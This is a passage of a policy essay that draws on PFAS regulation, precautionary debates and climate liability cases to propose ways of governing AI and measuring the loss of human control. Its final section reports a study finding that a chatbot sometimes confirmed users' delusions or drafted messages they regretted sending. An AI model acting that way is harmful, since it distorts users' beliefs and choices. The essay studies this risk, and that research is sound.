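The auditors found that when the EU bans one PFAS, firms often replace it with another that is already on the market. Makers of fluoropolymers, the plastics that coat non-stick pans, replaced a PFAS called PFOA with GenX, and in 2019 the EU listed GenX as a substance of very high concern too.

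Such substitution is a predictable response to the rules. A chemical that toxicologists have studied for thirty years has a list of known hazards, while a related chemical that nobody has studied has none. Canada's questionnaire for automated decisions rewards ignorance in the same way.

The EU wrote its main chemicals law, REACH, partly to remove this advantage. Since 2007, its "no data, no market" rule has required companies that make or import at least one tonne of a substance a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply data on its properties and hazards, with more data required at higher volumes.

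The auditors concluded that the slogan has remained largely theoretical for PFAS, because the law has not produced enough information to assess the hazards of most of them. One reason may be that companies do not have to register polymers, or substances below one tonne a year. The one-tonne threshold works much like the lake's 100-kilogram rule. A third of the 27 member states carried out no targeted checks on PFAS between 2020 and 2025.

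REACH also shifts less of the burden of proof to companies than its slogan suggests. A company must supply data on an ordinary registered substance, but it does not have to prove the substance safe. To restrict it, the authorities must still show that it poses an unacceptable risk. Companies must ask permission and justify each use only for chemicals on a special list of the most worrying substances.

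### Restricting the whole group

In January 2023, authorities in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed to restrict all PFAS at once. These substances all persist, which makes mistakes so hard to correct. The authorities reversed the usual order of inquiry by treating persistence as reason enough to restrict the whole group, then asking which uses deserve an exemption. Officials would argue about a limited number of uses, such as ski wax or heart valves, instead of thousands of molecules. A company also could not escape the restriction by switching to an untested PFAS.

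Two ECHA committees have assessed the proposal. The risk committee confirmed the hazards and found existing rules insufficient to control emissions. It also wanted any exempt uses to carry conditions such as labelling and instructions for safe disposal, according to slides by ECHA (2026). The socio-economic committee weighed the costs, the alternatives and the time each industry would need. Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* reports that this committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, almost five and a half years after the formal process began. The opinion supports a ban with specific exceptions, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Comitê da UE defende restrições aos chamados “químicos eternos”* (2026).

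No restriction on the whole PFAS group is in force yet. The European Commission has to draft one, the member states vote on the draft, and the European Parliament and the Council can then object. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) dates the new legislation to early 2027.

The size of the exemptions will determine how much the restriction achieves. A study for the European Parliament, summarised by the compliance service CDX, found that aerospace, defence, green energy and semiconductor firms often have no technically feasible substitute. It recommended exemptions without a time limit for critical sectors. But in their March 2026 opinions, the committees advised removing or cutting back many of the exemptions in the original proposal, according to the law firm Covington's *ECHA launches a new public consultation on a proposed universal ban* (2026).

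Regulating PFAS as a group has also delayed action on individual substances. Since the five countries made their proposal, the EU has started no new procedures to restrict an individual PFAS. Everyone has waited for the decision on the whole group, and meanwhile the stock of PFAS has grown. Some countries are no longer waiting, including Sweden, which plans its own ban in everyday products (Euronews' *Sweden to ban cancer-causing ‘forever chemicals’ sooner than EU* (2026)). The Commission responds that a restriction on more than 10,000 substances must be legally robust. That is a fair point about the group proposal, but it doesn't explain why the EU has started no smaller ones in the meantime.

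Regulators who assess AI one model at a time will have the same problem, and sooner. If an authority spent two years studying the benefits ministry's drafting software, its findings would formally apply only to versions that the offices had already replaced. The authority could instead regulate all software that drafts benefits decisions as a group, and let suppliers earn exemptions. The EU's AI Act already does this in part by listing high-risk uses instead of products. Grouping is harder for AI because two drafting programs may share only a purpose, whereas PFAS share a chemical bond. One program might make caseworkers passive while the other prompts them to think, so suppliers would need a quick way to earn exemptions.

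### Does precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the precautionary principle, most fully in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that if people must avoid any step that might cause serious harm until someone has proved it safe, they must also avoid regulation, because regulation can cause serious harm too. For example, banning PFAS could leave surgeons without an implant, while allowing them could give people cancer. A strong version of the principle would therefore forbid every option, including doing nothing.

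Sunstein thinks people miss this because they pay more attention to dangers that are new, vivid or caused by technology than to the dangers of going without the technology. In American food law, for example, a 1958 clause bars any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals at any dose, and regulators invoked it against artificial sweeteners because of studies on rats. The clause takes no account of what people would have eaten instead, which may well have been sugar.

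Sunstein doesn't object to the mild Rio version, which only bars governments from using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay and requires some comparison by referring to cost-effective measures. He objects to the rule that proponents must prove safety, and to the rule that uncertainty justifies action when people apply it to only one side of the choice.

Defenders of stronger precaution have answered by adding a test of proportionality. In 2000 the European Commission issued guidance that precautionary measures should match the level of protection officials have chosen, take account of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and remain open to revision. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds a consistency requirement: a precaution must pass the same test that people use to justify it. If the test is to avoid plausible threats to life, it supports a ban on PFAS in ski wax,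 because the PFAS plausibly threaten lives and slower skis do not. But if a heart implant contains PFAS and has no substitute, both the implant and a ban on it fail the test. The principle can't settle that case, so officials have to compare how many people each choice would harm.

This reply keeps precaution from leading to paralysis, but makes it more like ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The PFAS restriction proposal has the same structure. One committee asked whether PFAS are dangerous, the other asked what a ban would cost, and most of the remaining disagreement is about exemptions.

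Others would keep the principle only for catastrophic or irreversible harm, and Sunstein himself defends versions of this. An invented example shows why irreversibility matters even to someone who only wants to maximise expected benefit. A regulator can approve a chemical now or wait two years for a study. Approving it now would bring €20 million in benefits over those two years, but the chemical has a 10% chance of being harmful.

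- If it breaks down quickly, two years of sales would do at most €50 million of damage before a ban ended it. The expected damage is €5 million, so the regulator should approve.
- If it persists, the same two years of sales would do €1 billion of damage over the following century. The expected damage is €100 million, so the regulator should wait.

The chance of harm is the same in both cases, but waiting is worth more in the second because it preserves a choice that approval would eliminate.

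Restricting a product can cause irreversible harm, just as allowing it can. For example, a patient may die waiting for regulators to approve an implant. The narrower principle gives clear advice only when the irreversible harm on one side is much larger or more likely than on the other. This is easy to judge for ski wax, but it is the main thing people disagree about with AI.

### From an excuse to a duty

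Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already requires states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They accept that most experts who warn of extinction say only that the risk is unclear and cannot be ruled out, not that extinction is likely. But they argue that the possible harm is so large and final that uncertainty cannot justify doing nothing. They combine the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law, with the human right to life, which obliges states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them.

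This argument depends more on the right to life than on the precautionary principle. Under the Rio Declaration, states should not use uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, but that alone does not establish that they must act. Human rights law can provide the basis for that duty, because a state that knows of a real threat to people's lives and ignores it may violate their rights. It is unsettled how far this duty extends to threats of unknown probability.

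The principle's legal status is also unsettled. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact contours. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making the precautionary approach part of customary law, but did not say that it already binds every state. Even if a court accepted the whole argument for applying the principle to AI, its ruling would establish a duty to act but give little guidance on whether to require licences, cap compute or impose a ban.

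The argument would also cover only part of the harm that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If people remained alive and comfortable but lost influence over important decisions, the right to life would offer them little protection. A lawyer would have to argue from political rights instead, and courts are less used to applying precaution to those.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes AI as part of a complex system, in which many connected parts interact and small changes can have large effects. A power cut, for example, can take down the internet connections that other power stations rely on, causing further power cuts. AI products are linked in a similar way because thousands of them run on the same few models. A defect in one model can appear at once in every product that uses it, so failures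 that look independent may share a cause.

In such systems, the case for strong intervention can weaken as the evidence improves. Closing borders can contain an epidemic while cases are few, but at that stage officials know little about the disease. By the time they know more, it may have spread too far for closed borders to help. Suppose two of the benefits ministry's 50 offices install software that decides claims unaided, and the number of offices using it doubles every six months. A two-year study that begins on the first day will finish when 32 offices depend on the software.

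This is a good argument for giving regulators the power and staff to act early. It also offers a test of proportionality, since an isolated system can do less damage than one connected to banks, hospitals and other AI systems. But if nobody can predict what AI will do in a complex society, the effects of rules about AI can't be reliably predicted either. Kolt and colleagues therefore borrow adaptive management from environmental law. They observe that existing AI frameworks allow for revision but don't specify what information should lead to it. Nelson's exception for extreme existential risks applies here too.

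Many researchers would rather see evidence before governments write rules. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues called for AI policy based on a scientific understanding of the risks and of what reduces them. Rules based on guesses may burden the wrong companies, miss the real danger and make later rules harder to pass. The history of PFAS partly supports this concern, since a ban on one chemical may have done little good when it led firms to switch to an untested substitute.

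Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell objected in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof can delay action on risks that are hard to study, and that companies have an interest in demanding it. They would begin with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to register models, document them and report incidents. Much of this fits with what the other side wants. The sensible part of REACH is a similar duty to supply data, but the audit suggests that such a duty achieves little if the exemptions are wide and nobody checks the data.

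More evidence would not end the dispute, because the conclusions people draw from a study depend on their assumptions about what it didn't measure. Toxicologists usually measure the effects of a chemical or radiation at high doses, then use the results to estimate the effects of low doses. Suppose a dose of 100 units gives 1% of people cancer. If risk is proportional to dose, 1 unit causes cancer in one person in 10,000, or 5,000 cases if 50 million people are exposed. If doses below 5 units are harmless, the same exposure causes no cases. Ordinary studies are too small to show which assumption is correct.

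The choice of assumption therefore determines the policy. American radiation rules have used the proportional assumption since the 1950s, and the nuclear regulator reaffirmed it in 2021. In May 2025 President Trump, citing no new evidence, ordered the regulator to reconsider it and adopt fixed limits within eighteen months. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* concludes from this that whoever controls the default assumptions also controls the conclusions.

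That essay recommends distinguishing risk assessment from risk management, as a 1983 report by the US National Research Council did. Risk assessment estimates how large a harm is and how certain anyone can be about it, while risk management decides what to do about it. When a developer announces that a model is safe enough to release, it usually does both at once, and outsiders cannot tell whether the tests showed a low risk or the company accepted a high one. Reporting the two separately would at least show where people disagree. The distinction matters a great deal for slow harms from AI, where the important assumption is whether small steps add to the harm. Someone who assumes that the first 10% of automation is harmless and someone who assumes that each step slightly reduces human control can read the same staffing figures and recommend opposite policies.

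Precaution means losing the good that AI would have done in the meantime. If the ministry's software cut the average wait for a decision from eight weeks to two, a two-year delay would add a total of 12 million weeks of waiting for its million claimants a year. Some of them would lose their homes during those weeks. These people are easier to identify than those whom caution would protect, and ignoring them in a precautionary rule would be the mistake that Sunstein describes.

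Often, though, a regulator can separate the benefit from the danger. Claimants gain from the software, whereas the loss of human control comes from the staff cuts that follow. If the ministry installed the software everywhere but kept 1,000 caseworkers it could otherwise dismiss, claimants would still get quick decisions. At $60,000 a post, keeping them would cost $60 million a year, or $60 per claim. That is expensive insurance against losing human control, and parliament might reasonably choose to keep fewer caseworkers. It is still a smaller sacrifice than the 12 million weeks of waiting, and it falls on the budget instead of on claimants.

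### Is dependence on AI reversible?

Strong precaution makes most sense for AI if dependence on it, like PFAS in a lake, is hard to reverse. An office can switch off its AI software in a minute, and the software leaves no residue, but the office may find it hard to regain the ability to work without it.

Human skill recovers quickly from a moderate loss but very slowly, or never, from a complete one. Suppose that an experienced caseworker can train one newcomer over two years. An office that has gone from 40 caseworkers to 20 could be back at full strength in two years. With five left it would take six years, and with one left it would take twelve. With none, the office would have to find teachers elsewhere, and if every office had lost its caseworkers, there would be no teachers to find. A persistent chemical, by contrast, declines by the same small percentage each year however much of it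 there is. Dependence on AI is therefore more reversible than PFAS pollution for most of the decline in skill, which is a reason to allow experiments. It may become less reversible when few experienced staff remain, which is a reason to protect them strictly.

Some products of AI persist. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, people can copy them without limit and no authority can recall every copy. Newer models will outperform it, but people can still use it for any harm it could help with when it was released. AI-generated text also accumulates, and Kolt and colleagues cite studies suggesting that it makes up a growing share of online content. It is difficult to detect and filter out, and under some conditions training on it makes later models worse. Unlike a polluted river, however, the internet has archives from before AI-generated text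 spread.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, gradual disempowerment would be worse than PFAS contamination in one respect. People who lost their economic and political importance would also lose the means to insist on getting it back, whereas PFAS in a river do not weaken the parliament that wants to remove them. A country could still be able to train and pay caseworkers, but its government might no longer have a reason to hire them.

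## Climate change in court: who answers for harm that everyone contributes to

Precautionary rules apply before anyone has proved harm. Once damage has happened, its victims want compensation, and courts usually decide who owes it by asking what caused the damage. Climate change makes this hard because everyone has contributed to it. Since 2024, two American states, a German appeal court and the International Court of Justice have all looked for ways to hold someone responsible anyway.

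### Why the usual test clears everyone

Suppose an angling club at the hypothetical lake sues the owner of one pipe over the dead fish. A court applying the but-for test asks whether the fish would still have died without that pipe. They would have, because the other 399 pipes discharge more than twice what the lake can absorb. The owner wins, and each of the other 399 owners would win too, even though the 400 pipes together caused all the deaths.

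Judges sometimes depart from this test. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman with a tumour could not find out which company had made the hormone drug her mother took during pregnancy. The Supreme Court of California let her seek damages from the main manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. They had all used the same formula, so a company with a tenth of the sales had probably caused about a tenth of the harm. In 2001, New York's highest court refused to extend this rule to handguns, partly because guns are not interchangeable.

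Tonnes of carbon dioxide are as interchangeable as those pills, so a share of emissions is a reasonable guide to a share of the harm. Deciding who must answer for that share is harder, because nearly all emissions have been lawful.

### States that fail to regulate

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court, gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. Such opinions are not binding, but Foster (2025) points out in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion* that they often clarify binding law. The judges relied partly on custom, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding. One of these rules requires every state to prevent significant harm to the environment beyond its borders.

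The judges held that this duty covers harm from the cumulative effect of many states' and companies' acts, even when any one state's share of responsibility is hard to identify. They could hold this because the duty concerns conduct. A state breaks the law if it fails to act with due diligence, that is, to use all the means at its disposal to prevent the harm. Emitting greenhouse gases is not in itself a breach, and neither is continued warming. Rich states must do more than poor ones, and the standard rises as the science improves. The precautionary principle also helps set the standard, so a state may not ignore plausible signs of danger.

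Due diligence includes passing laws that limit companies' emissions, then monitoring compliance and enforcing those laws. Foster calls this duty to regulate private actors the opinion's "golden thread". The duty avoids much of the problem of many hands, because judges can hold a government responsible for what it allowed without dividing the blame among companies, as Justice Burke did in the Blueberry River case.

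The judges also allowed states to assess emissions through general procedures that cover many activities at once, much like a programmatic statement under NEPA. But they wanted particularly significant projects assessed separately, and those assessments might include downstream effects. Two months earlier, the US Supreme Court had let a railway's regulator leave such effects out of its review.

An injured state must still prove causation to get compensation. Some governments had told the United Nations court that nobody could prove causation for a harm as diffuse as climate change, while others wanted the judges to presume it. The court rejected both positions and required "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the damage. A claimant must show that climate change caused the flood, drought or other event, which scientists can often establish. It must also show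 how much of the damage is due to a particular state's breach, which judges would decide case by case.

The opinion contains no formula for this, but a hypothetical example shows how small such a claim might become. Suppose a storm does €100 million of damage to an island state, and scientists attribute 40% of it to climate change. If another state has produced 5% of the world's emissions, its share would be €2 million. If proper regulation would have prevented only 20% of those emissions, the share due to its breach would be €400,000. The two states could dispute all three percentages.

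The opinion is more useful for making states act than for compensating victims. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* lists the consequences of a breach as stopping the breach, guaranteeing not to repeat it and making full reparation. Any state may demand that another stop, even if it has suffered no special damage, but only an injured state may claim reparation for itself.

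### A Peruvian farmer and a German power company

A lawsuit against a company cannot postpone the question of causation this way. In 2015, Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide who lives below a glacial lake in the Peruvian Andes, sued the German power company RWE. He argued that its emissions had helped melt the glaciers and raise the risk of a flood that could destroy his house. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* puts RWE's share of emissions since the Industrial Revolution at about 0.38%. Lliuya asked the company to pay the same share of the cost of protecting his property, roughly €17,000.

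The regional court in Essen dismissed the claim on the same argument that cleared the 400 pipe owners. According to the law firm Ashurst, the court reasoned that the flood risk would remain even without RWE's emissions, and that everyone's emissions had mixed so thoroughly that nobody could trace harm to a single company.

The higher court in Hamm disagreed. In May 2025 it found that RWE's emissions could count as a necessary condition of the harm, and that other companies' contributions did not change this. The courts could disagree partly because the result of the but-for test depends on how one describes the harm. RWE's emissions fail the test if the harm is the existence of a flood risk, which would exist without them, but pass if the harm is the risk at its present size, because every tonne has added to it. Similarly, one pipe at the lake makes no difference to whether the fish die,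 but it adds 60 kilograms of phosphorus to the water each year.

RWE argued that its 0.38% share of emissions was still too small to matter. The Hamm judges replied that they could not assess its contribution from the percentage alone and had to compare RWE with other contributors. One study ranked RWE 42nd among the world's largest corporate emitters, so by that standard its contribution was substantial.

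This comparison works because companies' emissions are very unequal. The 400 pipes at the invented lake each contribute the same 0.25% of the phosphorus, which is not far below RWE's share of emissions. A judge who compared the pipes would have to hold all of their owners liable or none.

The judges rejected two more of RWE's defences. They found that the company could have known since the mid-1960s that burning coal contributed to melting glaciers, because a company of its size has to keep up with the science. They also held that RWE could be liable for lawful emissions, because a German permit to run a power station did not oblige a farmer in Peru to tolerate damage to his house.

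Lliuya lost on the facts. Court-appointed experts estimated a 1% chance of a flood reaching his property within 30 years, which the judges considered too low to count as an imminent threat. His side wanted to multiply that figure by two to four because a warmer climate would make the mountainsides less stable. The judges thought the experts had already accounted for this, and added that even the higher figure would be below 5%.

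Critics call this requirement too strict, and it does leave a gap for diffuse harm. If 1,000 families each lived below a different glacial lake with a 1% risk of flooding, about ten would probably be flooded, but all 1,000 would lose in court until one of the lakes became much more dangerous. The rule also protects companies from paying for disasters that will probably never happen to the person suing them.

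*A German Court Goes Green* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, stresses that the statements on liability do not bind other courts, because the judges didn't need them to decide the case. They are still the most detailed answer so far to the claim that nobody can be liable for a small share. According to EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* (2025), the presiding judge also said that if a polluter definitively refused to help prevent a threatened harm, a court could make it liable for its share before anyone had spent money on protection. Four residents of the Indonesian island of Pari have brought a similar claim in Switzerland against the cement company Holcim, whose estimated share is 0.42%.

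RWE's share depends on which total its emissions are divided by. *Haftung für globale Emissionen*, a note by the German parliament's research service, puts it at 0.38% of industrial carbon dioxide emissions or 0.24% of all carbon dioxide emissions. With the lower figure, Lliuya's claim would have been worth less than €11,000.

Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025) reports the court's reasoning that Lliuya did not abuse his rights by asking for so little. But the lawsuit was still a poor way to pay for flood protection. Winning after almost ten years in court would have covered less than half a percent of the cost, and Lliuya would have had to sue many more companies to recover the rest.

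### A bill for every large producer

Vermont and New York tried to avoid this by charging all the large fossil fuel companies at once. Their climate superfund laws take their name from a 1980 federal law that makes polluters pay to clean up toxic waste sites. *Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) describes Vermont's law as applying to companies responsible for more than a billion metric tons of greenhouse gases over about twenty years. Each company must pay its share of what climate change costs the state, whether or not it did anything wrong.

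New York's law, signed in December 2024, would raise $75 billion over 25 years for flood defences, drainage and other protection. It covers emissions from 2000 to 2024 anywhere in the world, and state officials would calculate each company's share, according to *New York appeals climate Superfund rulings* (2026). Suppose the companies above the threshold had together caused 400 billion tons of emissions. A company responsible for 8 billion tons would owe 2% of the $75 billion, or $1.5 billion.

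A company responsible for 1.01 billion tons would owe about $190 million, while one responsible for 0.99 billion would owe nothing. The lake's 100-kilogram rule had a similar gap, but it does less damage here. The emissions have already happened, so companies can't split themselves up to get below the threshold, and a few dozen large bills are far cheaper to collect than thousands of small ones. But because the bills are based on past emissions, the law gives companies no direct way to lower them by polluting less in future.

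The legislators decided in advance that these companies had contributed to the harm, so the state did not have to prove causation in separate lawsuits. But *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that 22 states led by West Virginia, the US Chamber of Commerce and several industry groups sued to stop New York's law. On 31 August 2026 a federal judge, Brenda Sannes, ruled for them. She held that the law would in effect regulate greenhouse gases, which the federal Clean Air Act does not leave to a single state, and that it intruded on foreign policy by charging companies for emissions around the world.

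New York had argued that it was collecting money for damage at home, not regulating anyone's pollution. New York has a point, since a charge on emissions from 2000 to 2024 can't change how much anyone emitted in those years, although companies might fear similar charges later. Sannes relied on a 2021 appeal ruling, criticised by some legal scholars, that had treated New York City's claim for climate damages as a form of regulation.

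A second federal judge blocked the law on similar grounds in September (Law360's *NY's Landmark Climate Change Superfund Blocked Again*), and New York appealed both rulings in October. The federal government has also sued to stop Vermont's law. A Justice Department statement, reposted in CFW's *New York Judge Blocks State of New York’s Unconstitutional Climate Superfund Act* (2026), gives the same two grounds, along with other constitutional objections.

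A pending US Supreme Court decision may supersede all these cases. On 5 October the Court heard oil companies argue that Boulder, Colorado, cannot sue them in a state court for climate damage. Kusnetz (2026), in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*, reports that more than two dozen similar claims could depend on the result. KSUT's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026) reported that no decision was expected for several months. Experts told Law360, in *High Court Case Looms Over State Climate Superfund Fights*, that the decision might make Sannes's ruling much less important.

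So far the courts have objected to a state making the law, but they have not ruled that the shares are impossible to calculate. Congress could meet both of Sannes's main objections by passing a federal version, but the current government supports the companies.

### What would an AI developer's share be?

Frazier, a legal scholar, proposed in October 2024 that states apply Vermont's idea to AI. If AI contributed to a rise in cyberattacks, the developers of the models involved would pay part of the public cost of recovery. If AI caused unemployment, the large employers whose use of AI had contributed most would help pay for retraining and support. Frazier would charge developers even when someone else misused their models, much as car makers are held responsible for defective cars. He hopes the prospect of having to pay would persuade companies to release models more carefully and automate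 more slowly.

Climate superfund laws charge companies for decades of past conduct, which raises the question of whether a state may penalise what was lawful at the time. An AI superfund could avoid that question by announcing its rules now and charging only for later conduct. Companies could then still reduce their bills by changing their behaviour.

It is hard to find a replacement for tonnes when dividing the bill for AI harm. Frazier suggests that the division may be easier than people think, because a few companies dominate the market. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accounted for 45 foundation models when he wrote, and some of their products had more than 100 million monthly users. A state could use these numbers to decide whom to investigate, but neither measures harm. Suppose a state wants to recover $1 billion from two developers. Developer A runs a popular free chatbot, and developer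 B sells software to businesses.

| How the state divides the bill | Developer A pays | Developer B pays |
|---|---|---|
| By users (900 million and 100 million) | $900 million | $100 million |
| By text processed (40% and 60%) | $400 million | $600 million |
| By jobs their customers cut (10,000 and 90,000) | $100 million | $900 million |

All three counts could be accurate, so each developer would lobby for the one that favoured it. Carbon dioxide emitters have less room to do this because one tonne is interchangeable with another. AI products are more like the handguns than the hormone pills, because two models with equal sales can differ greatly in how easily criminals can misuse them. A developer that paid according to its market share would gain nothing from better safeguards.

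A state would therefore do better to measure each kind of harm differently. It could count the cyberattacks that investigators had traced to each model, although criminals who use downloaded models leave few traces. It could also count lost jobs, but someone would first have to show that AI caused the losses. Climate scientists face a similar problem when they ask whether climate change caused a flood, and they address it by comparing the real climate with a simulated one without human emissions. Economists have no equally trusted model of an economy without AI.

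Frazier thinks economists could identify the causes of unemployment with some precision over several years, but that seems optimistic for individual companies. An employer may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or stop hiring without announcing it. Frazier calls it a big "if" whether anyone can determine each company's share fairly and accurately. A superfund that charged both the developer and the employer would also have to divide the bill between them to avoid collecting twice for the same lost job.

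Within one sector the calculation can be much simpler. In the benefits ministry example, 45 offices had each cut 20 posts, leaving the country 300 caseworkers short of the 1,400 that parliament wanted. If training a new caseworker takes two years and costs $60,000 a year, training 300 would cost $36 million. The 45 offices had cut 900 posts in total, so each would owe $40,000 per post, or $800,000, and the five offices that had cut none would owe nothing. Dividing the cost this way is fairer than only banning further cuts.

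It works because the ministry knows how many posts each office cut, and because caseworkers in different offices can do much the same job. The money would still arrive after the cuts, so a charge would have to come early enough to discourage them, or pay for trainees while experienced caseworkers were still there to teach them. The charge would also give the software supplier no reason to change its product unless the supplier paid part of the charge.

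### Do states owe one another rules on AI?

A national superfund can do little about a developer abroad, and governments are now discussing common rules. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). A week later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said nations should agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026).

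Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

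A state that stays out of the Paris Call owes nothing under it, but the customary duty to prevent climate harm binds even states that have signed no climate treaty. Foster notes that this duty will still bind the United States after it withdraws from the Paris Agreement. The United Nations court also held that a state may not treat its climate policy as "an entirely voluntary contribution" that nobody else can scrutinise. A signatory of the Paris Call can decide for itself when outside testing is appropriate, so others have little to scrutinise.

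Extending that duty from the climate to AI would take a new legal argument. But the judges partly relied on a broader rule from a 1949 case, under which a state must not knowingly allow people to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. That rule could cover a government that knew a company's AI agents were attacking hospitals abroad and did nothing.

It fits gradual disempowerment much less well. If the benefits ministry dismisses its caseworkers, the country's own citizens bear the loss. Other countries are affected indirectly, for example when they automate to keep up with a rival, and that pressure does not obviously violate anyone's rights. The duty to co-operate is a closer parallel. States must try in good faith to agree on collective action, because no state can protect the climate alone, but they do not have to conclude climate treaties. If Kulveit and colleagues'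 hypothesis is right, their argument about competition between states would support a similar duty for AI.

Such a duty would also need facts that governments do not yet collect. The judges could call each state's contribution to climate change measurable partly because a UN convention requires states to report their emissions. Governments would learn from the Paris Call's alerts about an AI agent that broke into a hospital's computers, but not about a ministry that had lost half its caseworkers over five years. The Manchester Compact could fill this gap if its disclosure rules covered slow changes as well as incidents. It already names human control as the thing to protect, although Burnham mainly warned about AI that improves itself without human direction.

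Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). A government with a duty like the one on climate could not wait for others, since it would have to regulate its own companies while it negotiated. Waiting makes some sense for limits on the most capable models, because developers could move abroad or fall behind foreign competitors. It makes much less sense for rules about a government's own use of AI, since a law requiring benefits offices to keep enough caseworkers, for example, would not drive developers out of the country.

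## Measuring the loss of human control

Governments report their greenhouse gas emissions, but none reports how much control people have over government decisions, the economy or culture. A government can still regulate single uses of AI, but it cannot set an ambient limit, because nobody could tell whether the country had exceeded it.

Dutch critical loads rest on tests of how plants respond to nitrogen. Researchers have proposed many ways to measure human control, but they have much less evidence of how those measures relate to harm, and nobody knows what value would be too low.

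### What governments could count

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Governments could collect some of them now.

| System | Proposed measure | Could a government collect it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of national income | Yes, statistics offices already publish it |
| Economy | AI's share of national income, separate from labour and capital | No, national accounts have no such category |
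| Economy | Share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes | Only by survey, with an agreed definition |
| Economy | Spending by AI systems that nobody supervises | Only if banks had to label such payments |
| Culture | Share of popular content that people mainly made | Partly, because AI-generated text is hard to detect |
| Culture | How many people have personal relationships with AI, and how deep these are | Yes, by survey |
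| Culture | How well models can sway emotions, persuade or invent ideologies | Yes, by testing the models |
| State | Complexity of legislation | Yes, from published laws |
| State | AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces | Partly, because security forces keep secrets |
| State | How well elections and other democratic mechanisms influence outcomes | Partly, through research on policy and public opinion |

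The easiest measures to collect may be poor warnings. In a simplified model sketched by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it can do all of them. A government that tracked wages would see no sign of trouble until shortly before the collapse. The complexity of legislation is also an ambiguous sign, because laws were growing longer before anyone used AI to draft them.

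Training might give an earlier signal. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace. Suppose the benefits ministry used to train 100 new caseworkers a year and now trains ten. That drop would be visible before the older caseworkers retire and staff numbers fall.

Combining such measures into one index would give a government a single figure on which to set a limit, but the result would depend on how much weight each system received. Suppose a country scores 80 out of 100 for human influence over each of the three systems. Five years later it scores 60 for the economy, 80 for culture and 90 for the state, because firms have automated heavily while parliament has improved its oversight. The average has fallen to 77 if the systems are weighted equally, but risen to 82 if the state counts for 60% and the other two for 20% each.

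A minimum for each score would prevent a gain in one system from hiding a loss in another. Kulveit and colleagues would also track AI's role where one kind of power turns into another, as in lobbying and financial regulation.

### Signs of disempowerment in chatbot conversations

There is some evidence about individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

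The researchers consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. A transcript rarely shows someone's values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe". A conversation counted as severe if, for example, the chatbot confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot.

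About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs, and about one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. In 0.048% of all conversations, users appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs, and some had acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their values, typically by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

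These rates are low, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs. The rates are also imprecise. Claude's grades were within one step of a human grader's in over 95% of the cases checked, but that is a loose test on a four-step scale. Severe cases are so rare that if Claude had wrongly graded just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of the roughly 1,140 severe cases would be mistakes. The grading can also miss cases, because users who regret following the chatbot's advice may never return to tell it so.

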